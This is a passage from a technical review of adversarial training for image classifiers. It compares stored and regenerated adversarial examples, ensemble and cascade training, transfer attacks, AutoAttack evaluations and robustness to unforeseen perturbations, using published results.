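The attack on the original weights produces (1, 4), which the classifier gets wrong. The developer stores this example and its mirror image, (−1, −4), and retrains. The new weights, (1, 1), keep the clean and stored examples as far from the boundary as possible, and the classifier gets them all right by a wide margin. But lowering the second feature now lowers the score, so the same attack moves that feature in the opposite direction and succeeds again.

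If the developer adds the new examples to the stored set and retrains once more, the best weights are (1, 0), and no change within the budget can fool the classifier. Two rounds are enough here because there are only two features. A photograph has thousands of pixel values and a network has millions of parameters, so a few rounds may leave many weaknesses. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues used it runs a new round at every update, tens of thousands in all.

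Goodfellow and colleagues were already generating fresh examples during training in 2014, writing that they "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" to suit the current network. Their adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made on the network itself and 19.6% of those made on an ordinary network of the same kind. The fresh examples fooled it no more often than the transferred ones, so it had not merely learned to resist old examples. However, an attack with access to the network's parameters should succeed more often than one without, so the slightly lower success rate of the fresh examples may be an early sign of gradient masking.

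### Retraining a breast-cancer classifier

In *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2020) used stored examples instead. They trained a classifier on a public collection of breast-tissue images with two classes, cancer and no cancer. It passed each image through VGG16, a standard pretrained convolutional network, and then through a few fully connected layers. The researchers attacked the classifier with FGSM, BIM and PGD, added the resulting examples to the training data, and retrained it.

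The retrained classifier got 92.0% of the stored examples right, averaged over three runs. When the researchers attacked it again, they easily found new examples that fooled it. They concluded that adversarial training leads to an "inexhaustible circle of attacking and defending."

*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) extends the study. This version reports that 90% of the stored examples were blocked and that accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. It calls adversarial training "a never-ending defense."

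That description fits the procedure they tested but not adversarial training in general. When the developer regenerates the examples at every update, the cycle of attack and retraining happens during training, and the finished network can withstand a fresh attack without another round. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against fresh 40-step PGD. Regeneration doesn't guarantee success, though. Their wide CIFAR-10 network was only 45.8% accurate against fresh 20-step PGD, compared with 3.5% for a normally trained network of the same design.

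How the researchers retrained the classifier may also have contributed to the failure. According to the 2024 version, they retrained only the fully connected layers and left VGG16 unchanged. Its features therefore remained as easy to disturb as before. Hua and colleagues had the same problem when they retrained only a network's last layer on freshly generated attacks. Regenerating the examples might not have fixed the breast-cancer classifier unless the researchers had also retrained VGG16.

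Neither version states the perturbation budget, step size or number of steps, or gives a success rate for the new attacks. Neither compares the classifier with one retrained on clean images alone. Some of the stored examples would probably have stopped working after any retraining, because adversarial examples often fail on a network with different parameters. The 90% figure therefore can't show how much the classifier gained from training on the examples.

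The researchers proposed two other defences. The first passes the data through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. It blocked 60% to 70% of the stored examples, depending on its position, and with it in place some of the new examples needed changes large enough for a person to see. The second checks for a series of very similar images, which suggests that somebody is building an adversarial example by trial and error. It detected 99.5% of these attempts but none of the stored examples. It also can't detect an attacker who builds the example on a copy of the network and submits only the result.

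### Borrowing examples from fixed networks

Even freshly generated examples protect poorly if training masks the network's gradients, because the attacks used in training then become weaker. This happened with one-step adversarial training on ImageNet in 2016. Tramèr and colleagues found that a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on an adversarially trained one.

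The examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an ordinary Inception v4 to misclassify 31.1% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only become better at resisting one-step attacks, its examples should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed parameters. For each batch, they chose at random between the network in training and the fixed ones, made one-step examples on the chosen network, and replaced half of the clean images with them. Training can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks, and the developer can compute those networks' gradients in advance.

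They tested the results with 20 transferred attacks, made on three networks not used in training and on a combination of the three. The table gives ImageNet accuracy at a budget of about 16, with the most damaging transferred attack in the last column.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
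| Inception v3, own one-step examples | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, plus two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, plus three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, own one-step examples | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, plus two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

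Training on examples borrowed from other, fixed networks raised accuracy against transferred attacks by about seven points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third fixed network gave Inception v3 almost no further benefit, which suggests that generating examples separately from the network being trained matters more than variety. On the two Inception v3 networks, the white-box one-step attack reached 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss, so their gradients had become more informative.

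White-box iterative attacks still defeated these networks about as often as they defeated the network trained only on its own one-step examples. Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to resist attackers who had no access to the parameters. Their Inception-ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 defence competition. Its accuracy was 95.3% under other entrants' attacks, on pictures chosen to be easy.

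They also proved a bound on the network's loss under future transferred attacks. The bound is the sum of the loss on the training attacks, a term for how much the ranking of networks by robustness differs between the training and future attacks, and some terms that shrink with more data. The guarantee is therefore useful only if future attacks resemble those used in training, and attackers soon found much stronger attacks.

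### Stronger transfer attacks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed BIM so that each step follows a running sum of gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

With μ = 0, this is BIM. They used μ = 1, which gives every earlier gradient the same weight as the latest one. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a single large gradient from dominating. The steps become steadier, so the attack is less likely to end at a peak in the loss that exists only on the network used to create it.

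Examples made with this attack on one ordinary network fooled the three ensemble-trained networks at most 26% of the time. To raise that rate, Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once by averaging their class scores, then tested the resulting examples on a seventh, which was ensemble-trained. The six included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had access to similarly defended models.

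Later attackers didn't need those. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) made their examples on four ordinary networks. At each step, they combined gradients from resized and dimmed copies of the picture and smoothed the result, so the attack depended less on exact pixel positions. They began with five exploratory steps, each ten times the usual size, then restarted from the clean picture, keeping only the accumulated direction. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) used only two ordinary networks.

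The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack fooled the ensemble-trained networks. The first four rows use ε = 16.

| Attack | Made on | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Six other networks | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Momentum | Six other networks | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Momentum with altered copies | Four ordinary networks | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
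| Strongest 2022 attack | Four ordinary networks | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Multi-scale attack of 2025 | Two ordinary networks | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

Using altered copies evidently made a large difference. The exploratory steps alone, run on a single Inception v3, changed the success rate against these targets by at most one percentage point.

Ensemble training protected the networks against the transfer attacks of 2017 but did not make them robust to all changes within the budget. Other adversarially trained networks did much better. The strongest 2022 attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on 30.9% of pictures and an adversarially trained Swin-B on 25.2%, compared with 92.3% for an ordinary Swin-B. The attack may not have caused some of the two robust networks' errors, since robust ImageNet models often misclassify a fifth or more of clean pictures.

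### Borrowing iterative examples from a defended network

Tramèr and colleagues used one-step examples from ordinary networks. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, used BIM examples from a network that had already been adversarially trained. They had noticed that BIM examples transfer well between networks trained the same way. The table gives the accuracy of 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16. "Defended" networks were trained on one-step attacks, and each attack came from a network with different starting parameters.

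| Network under attack | BIM made on an ordinary network | BIM made on a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Defended | 55.8% | 28.5% |

Cascade adversarial training first trains a defended network and runs BIM against it on all the training images, at every whole-number budget from 1 to 16. It then trains a new network from the same starting parameters, using both these stored examples and fresh one-step examples generated against the new network. In each batch, 64 of the 128 images are adversarial.

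Some of their networks also used a pivot loss, which penalises the squared distance between the features of an attacked picture and those of its clean original. The clean features act as a fixed target, so the loss only pulls the attacked picture's features towards them.

The results below are for 110-layer networks under white-box attacks. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack is slow, Na and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. The last column counts the images that the attack could not make the network misclassify within a budget of 4.

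| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 16 | BIM, ε = 2 | BIM, ε = 4 | Carlini-Wagner, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4 |
| One-step, pivot loss | 92.3% | 91.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 7 |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 5 |
| Ensemble, pivot loss | 91.3% | 54.5% | 66.8% | 38.3% | 16 |
| Cascade, pivot loss | 91.5% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 15 |

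Cascade training raised accuracy against fresh BIM at ε = 4 from 9.2% to 33.4% with no loss of clean accuracy, and the pivot loss raised it further to 42.5%. A stored set can therefore give some protection against new examples, although it did not in the breast-cancer study. In cascade training, the whole network could change, and the stored examples covered sixteen budgets.

The cascade network's gain against BIM did not carry over to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without the pivot loss, it withstood that attack on five images out of 100, compared with four for one-step training, so much of its apparent robustness was specific to BIM. Even with the pivot loss, its 42.5% accuracy was measured at half the perturbation budget used against Mądry and colleagues' simple network, which reached 43.7% under 20-step PGD. However, that network had only 79.4% clean accuracy.

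Na and colleagues also reported large gains against transferred attacks. They tested each network against BIM examples from seven others at ε = 16, and the lowest accuracy rose from 27.9% for one-step training to 63.9% for cascade training with the pivot loss. But when they trained a second set of networks and swapped the roles of the two sets, this improvement disappeared, with lowest accuracies of 41.0% for one-step training and 40.9% for cascade training with the pivot loss.

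The method relies on BIM examples transferring between defended networks, and this transfer was also less reliable in deep networks. When one defended 110-layer network was attacked with BIM examples from another that had different starting parameters, it was still 73.2% accurate, compared with 28.5% for 20-layer networks. Na and colleagues therefore gave the new network the same starting parameters as the network that supplied the examples.

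### Attacks made on robust networks

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested transfer between robust networks on a larger scale, adversarially training 36 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They made attacks on small versions of four designs and tested them on eight larger networks, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained copy of each. The attack was a momentum method that averages gradients over versions of the picture from almost black to full brightness. The table gives average accuracy on 2,000 pictures at ε = 16.

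| Attack made on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks made on adversarially trained networks generally did more damage than attacks made on ordinary ones. This held in all 32 pairings of source and target design when the target was adversarially trained, and in 27 of 32 when the target was ordinary. Most of the exceptions were pairs from the same family. For example, attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 left an ordinary DenseNet-201 with 8.45% accuracy, while attacks made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 left it with 11.95%.

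This partly contradicts Na and colleagues, whose defended networks produced attacks that were weak against ordinary networks. The training method probably explains the difference. Na and colleagues trained their defended networks on one-step attacks, which can make a network's gradients misleading. Awad and colleagues used Shafahi and colleagues' faster version of PGD training, which gives real robustness.

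Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on similar, meaningful parts of the picture, so an attack that disrupts those parts affects many networks. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinarily trained one responded more to feathers and background. A few pictures like this illustrate the idea but can't establish that it is why the attacks affect many networks.

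The networks were trained at ε = 2 but tested at ε = 16. Many of them had already fallen below 10% accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 5, so they had little robustness left at ε = 16. Their 48.09% accuracy against attacks generated on ordinary networks mostly reflects how badly those attacks transferred. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained at ε = 16 would be equally vulnerable to attacks generated on one another.

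CIFAR-10 results at the training budget of ε = 8 show the same pattern, but the effect is smaller. Mądry and colleagues' robust network was 64.2% accurate against PGD examples from a robust copy, while Gupta and colleagues' similar network was 86.7% accurate against examples from an ordinary network. Attacks from another robust network are still weaker than fresh attacks on the target, but a developer who tests only with examples from ordinary networks can greatly overestimate robustness.

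## Attacks of kinds not used in training

A network trained on BIM or PGD should at least withstand a new run of the same attack, but an attacker can also use a better search algorithm, exceed the perturbation budget used in training, or alter the image in some other way. PGD-trained networks usually lose only a few points of robust accuracy to a better algorithm. They lose far more when the budget grows, and against some other kinds of change they do little better than normally trained networks.

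### A different algorithm within the same budget

Croce and Hein measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes. The automatic step size of Auto-PGD made little difference. Over 43 networks, accuracy averaged 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Replacing the standard loss with a ratio of class scores lowered the average to 48.53%. The ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

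Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the other two classes score 6 and 2. The ratio is −4/8 = −0.5, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 98%. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the ratio is still −0.5, but the probability rounds to exactly 1, which masks the gradient of the standard loss.

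AutoAttack aims the ratio version at nine wrong classes in turn, which lowered accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 46.03% to 44.28%. FAB also aims at nine classes. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, makes up to 5,000 queries and was usually the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST. The ratio version was the most reliable, never falling more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network.

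The table compares three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with defences by Wang and Zhang (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Mustafa and colleagues (2019). The budget is about 8 throughout.

| Network | Auto-PGD, standard loss | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
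| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% | 58% |
| *Fast is better than free* | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |

The first three networks lost between 2.9 and 4.6 points, and the three white-box attacks gave similar results on each. The other three lost more than 30 points each. Wang and Zhang's network looked robust against attacks using the standard loss but not against those using the ratio, which is consistent with vanishing gradients. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB had no effect and Square Attack reduced accuracy more than any white-box attack, another sign of gradient masking. Of the 49 networks without random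 components, 13 lost more than ten points and eight lost more than 30.

One PGD-trained network lost more robust accuracy than the rest. Rice and colleagues reported 28.1% on CIFAR-100, but Croce and Hein measured 18.95% with AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with the standard loss gave 20.57%, close to the 21.4% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training, after robust overfitting, so Croce and Hein may have tested the final network instead of the best one.

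Results from black-box attacks also suggest that PGD training gives real robustness. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran eleven attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network at ε = 8. The network was 48.3% accurate under BIM, which uses gradients, and 48.6% under NATTACK, which uses only the class scores, so an attacker without gradients did almost as well. Adversarial examples made on a TRADES network were much weaker and left Mądry and colleagues' network about 70% accurate.

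Defences that add randomness can look strong against black-box attacks for a different reason. In the same study, one such network was 79.7% accurate under NES, which estimates the gradient from repeated queries, but 23.5% accurate under BIM with the gradient averaged over the randomness. Croce and Hein retested nine randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and seven lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

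AutoAttack can miss harmful changes too. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools the network. They measured how close these sets and AutoAttack came to the best result from a large pool of attacks. Their sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to ten of 13 defences under per-pixel budgets and on all 13 under ℓ1 budgets. An AutoAttack figure is therefore still an upper limit on robustness, though a much tighter one than plain PGD gives.

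### Budgets larger than the training budget

If an attack finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each picture, its results give robust accuracy at every budget ε. Suppose the smallest changes for five pictures are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 14. At ε = 8 the network still classifies the last two correctly, so its robust accuracy is 40%, and at ε = 12 it is 20%. Plotting accuracy against ε gives a curve that falls to zero as the budget grows.

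Hou and Liu measured part of this curve by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of several budgets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The last row shows their single network for a range of budgets, a network that takes the attack budget as an input.

| Training budget | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.65% | 71.31% | 41.12% | 7.12% |
| 2 | 82.85% | 75.03% | 51.65% | 17.95% |
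| 4 | 80.64% | 74.22% | 56.07% | 26.78% |
| 8 | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% |
| Range from 0 to 8 | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

Robustness extends some way beyond the training budget. The network trained with a budget of 4 lost more than half its robust accuracy when the attack budget doubled to 8, but it was only 4.5 points behind the network trained at 8. The network trained at 1 had almost no robust accuracy against attacks at 8. The training budget mattered less on Tiny-ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 trained at 4 was 33.46% accurate under PGD at 8, compared with 36.76% for one trained at 8.

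Hou and Liu's results contradict their claim that their single network matches or beats the specialised ones under every attack they tried. At ε = 8, it beats the specialised network by 2.1 points under PGD but trails it by 6.0 under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-28-10, the single network reached 24.47% accuracy under AutoAttack and the specialised one reached 37.51%. The single WideResNet's accuracy was 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with fewer than eight points lower for the specialised one, so some gradient masking seems likely.

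They also tested the single network at budgets of 5, 6 and 7, which it had not been trained on. It beat the network trained at 8 by 2.7 to 4.0 points, apparently under PGD. These budgets all lie between two training budgets, so the test doesn't measure robustness to attacks larger than 8.

Networks do poorly against attacks above the usual budgets, even when trained to resist them. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet at many budgets and recorded the best accuracy any of them reached at each attack size, which was 66.9% at ε = 8, 40.1% at 16 and 12.9% at 32. Each attack was designed to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, and accuracy would have been lower still against attacks that counted any error as success.

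The decline can also be sudden, as it was when Gupta and colleagues tested their MNIST network trained without a delay on perturbations of 0.36 instead of 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh found that the threshold filters PGD training produces on MNIST switch on at pixel values of about 0.3 and 0.7. Raising a black pixel by 0.3 doesn't trigger the first threshold, but raising it by 0.36 does. If Gupta and colleagues' network used similar filters, this would explain the sudden decline.

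Accuracy falls at different rates for different defences as the attack budget grows, so the choice of budget can determine which defence looks best. Dong, Fu and colleagues found that TRADES beat PGD training at a budget of about 13 but lost to it at about 38. When Scionis and colleagues ranked defences under AutoAttack at different budgets, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten on ImageNet moved by at least two under per-pixel attacks.

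One proposal is to rank each defence by the average gap, across budgets, between its accuracy and the best accuracy of any defence at the same budget. This removes the need to choose one budget, but the ranking depends on which defences are compared.

### Total size, fog, snow and warping

Kang and colleagues tested their networks with eight kinds of attack. Two were the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. They called the other six unforeseen:

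- an ℓ1 attack
- Elastic, which warps the picture
- JPEG, which alters the frequencies that the image format stores
- Fog, which lays an artificial fog over the picture
- Snow, which adds flakes and adjusts their brightness and direction
- Gabor, which adds striped noise

In each case the attacker optimises the change against the network. The optimised snow was lighter than random snow but did more harm.

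To make the attacks comparable, they scored a network's accuracy relative to the best that adversarial training against the same attack had achieved:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies at those sizes)

For the ℓ∞ attack, the best accuracies at the six attack sizes add up to 362.8. A network that averages 50% over those sizes has a total of 300, which is 83% of 362.8, so it scores 83. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and the adversarially trained ones were trained against ten-step attacks of random size up to the stated budget.

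| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

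Training on per-pixel changes gave good protection against ℓ2 attacks, as Dong, Fu and colleagues also found. This is partly because the two sets of changes overlap. A picture in this experiment has about 150,000 pixel values, so an ℓ2 budget of 2,400 spread evenly over them changes each by about 6, which is within a per-pixel budget of 8.

The best ℓ∞-trained network scored only 42.3 against the unforeseen attacks. Raising the training budget from 8 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the other two. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have thought the network was getting more robust. Kang and colleagues concluded that large budgets make the network fit ℓ∞ changes too closely.

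The drop in clean accuracy can't be the main cause. It could contribute, since a network that errs on clean pictures also errs on lightly attacked ones. But the network trained at the largest ℓ2 budget still scored 50.5 on the unforeseen attacks, even though its clean accuracy of 68.3% was the lowest in the table.

Some protection against unforeseen attacks is possible with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Training at ε = 1 lowered clean accuracy by half a point and more than doubled the unforeseen score. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of the training images and uses no attacks, raised another ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The AugMix network was trained on all of ImageNet, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

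*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that developers still have little basis for predicting which attacks a defence will resist, and that few researchers have studied the problem. It also cites a regularisation method that improves robustness to unforeseen attacks, but stronger regularisation lowers clean accuracy.

### A few pixels or a small rotation

Tramèr and Boneh found larger failures. They trained the same wide network as Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel budget of 4 or an ℓ1 budget of 2,000. The ℓ1 budget can switch about eight of a picture's 3,072 pixel values from black to full brightness. Each accuracy below comes from 1,000 test pictures, and the last column counts a picture as correct only if the network resists both kinds of attack.

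| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, the worse for each picture | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Both, averaged | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |

Training on ℓ1 changes gave substantial resistance to ℓ∞ changes, but training on ℓ∞ changes gave little resistance to ℓ1 changes. The ℓ∞-trained network did even worse against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. Its accuracy was about 9%, barely above the ordinary network's 5.9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts resisted them about 83% of the time but had no resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.

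An ℓ1 attack can succeed without concentrating its changes on a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to each pixel value but kept the total budget the same. On ordinary networks, caps of 32 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. For example, an attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 succeeded on 96.0% of pictures without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16. The attacker has to apply the cap during the search, because clipping a finished attack could reduce its success rate by as much as 88 percentage points more than searching under the cap.

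Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks varied more in how much a cap on per-pixel changes helped them. An attack's ability to concentrate its changes on a few pixels should matter more for a network trained on ℓ∞ changes, because that training was meant to cover any attack whose cap is at or below the training budget. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network resisted per-pixel changes of up to 4 on 71.0% of pictures but ℓ1 changes on only 16.4%. If their PGD test came close to the worst case, on more than half of the pictures the ℓ1 attack succeeded only because it could change some values by more than 4.

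On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network was 91.1% accurate against ℓ∞ attacks but 12.1% against ℓ1 and 11.3% against ℓ2, about the same as an ordinary network. Gradient-based attacks failed to expose most of this weakness. The network was 78.1% accurate under an ℓ2 version of PGD, but an attack that used only the predicted classes lowered its accuracy to 14.0%.

The difference comes from the threshold filters. Most MNIST pixels are black, so most filters are off and have a gradient of zero. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels past 0.3 and switch their filters on, but the gradient doesn't show which pixels to choose. An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't switch these filters on, so their zero gradients don't hinder the attack.

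### Why resistance to one kind can work against another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that on some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. They used Tsipras and colleagues' data set, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but that budget is far too small to shift thousands of weak ones.

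With the numbers used earlier, a classifier that relies on the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but only 5% under the ℓ1 attack. One that averages the weak features has about 0.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.9% under the ℓ1 attack. Each classifier's two accuracies add up to 100%.

The theorem shows that no classifier does better. After an ℓ∞ attack on an example of class +1, the strong feature still usually points to +1, but the weak features point to −1. After an ℓ1 attack on an example of class −1, the strong feature usually points to +1, and the weak features still point to −1. The two attacked examples have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell them apart.

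Suppose it answers +1 on a share q of them. It is then right on a share q of the first group and 1 − q of the second. The same argument applies with the classes swapped, so

accuracy under ℓ∞ + accuracy under ℓ1 ≤ 100%

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 already reaches this limit, with 50% under each attack.

Rotations and shifts produce a similar conflict if the features form a grid. An attacker who can move the strong feature to any of N positions can hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those positions, but then it depends on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attack can reverse. The average error over the two attacks is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

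The conflict is less complete for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1-trained network's two robust accuracies add up to 119.6%, and those of the network trained on both kinds of attack add up to 128.2%. The theorem shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but not how much of the conflict on CIFAR-10 comes from the images and how much from the training method.

### The cost of training on several kinds

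Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to combine attacks in training. In the first, the developer runs every attack on each picture and trains on the attacked version with the highest loss. In the second, the developer trains on all the attacked versions and averages their losses. Both need one attack per kind of change, so computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the worse of an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack was 5.3 points less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks than one trained on ℓ∞ alone, and 3.7 points less accurate against ℓ1 attacks than one trained on ℓ1 alone. Its clean accuracy was between those of the networks trained on one attack. It classified all its attacked training pictures correctly, so it had enough capacity for both attacks but generalised less well to new pictures.

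Combining three kinds of attack worked worse on MNIST. Separate networks, each trained on one kind, reached 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, but the best network trained on all three resisted all of them on only 52.4% of images. It had learned the same threshold filters, which masked its gradients and so weakened the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in its training. Iterative attacks had avoided this problem when training used only ℓ∞ changes.

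Kang and colleagues found little benefit from combining kinds of attack when training on ImageNet pictures. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks took twice the computation of training on ℓ2 alone and raised the best score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks gave a best score of 72 against ℓ1 attacks, compared with 87 from training on ℓ1 alone.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change in one picture, using part of each budget. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on the networks trained on the worse of two attacks.

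| Training and test | Attacker chooses one kind | Attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes added little. For a linear classifier it adds nothing, because the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. But a small rotation moves the picture's contents, and an ℓ∞ attack applied afterwards can adapt to their new position. Training on each kind separately did not prepare the networks for this combination.

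### Delayed training against unfamiliar attacks

No published experiment appears to compare delayed and undelayed adversarial training on changes outside the training threat model, such as ℓ1 attacks, rotations or fog. Gupta and colleagues tested larger per-pixel budgets, where the delayed CIFAR-10 network lost its small advantage. The 2025 experiment with a clean first phase used AutoAttack. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses a method similar to delayed training, starting adversarial training from a clean-trained model. Removing that starting point lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but the paper tested robustness with white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, and the clean model also guided the rest of training.

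Delaying adversarial training could help or hurt robustness to new kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that fitting ℓ∞ attacks too closely reduces robustness to other kinds, and networks trained with a delay seem to fit their training attacks less closely. But during the clean phase a network learns to use patterns that are easy to alter, and ℓ∞ training may remove only those that small per-pixel changes can reach. Researchers could test this by training ResNet-50s at the same budget with clean phases of different lengths, then scoring them on Kang and colleagues' six unforeseen attacks. They would need to compare networks of similar clean accuracy, since the scores include very weak attacks.
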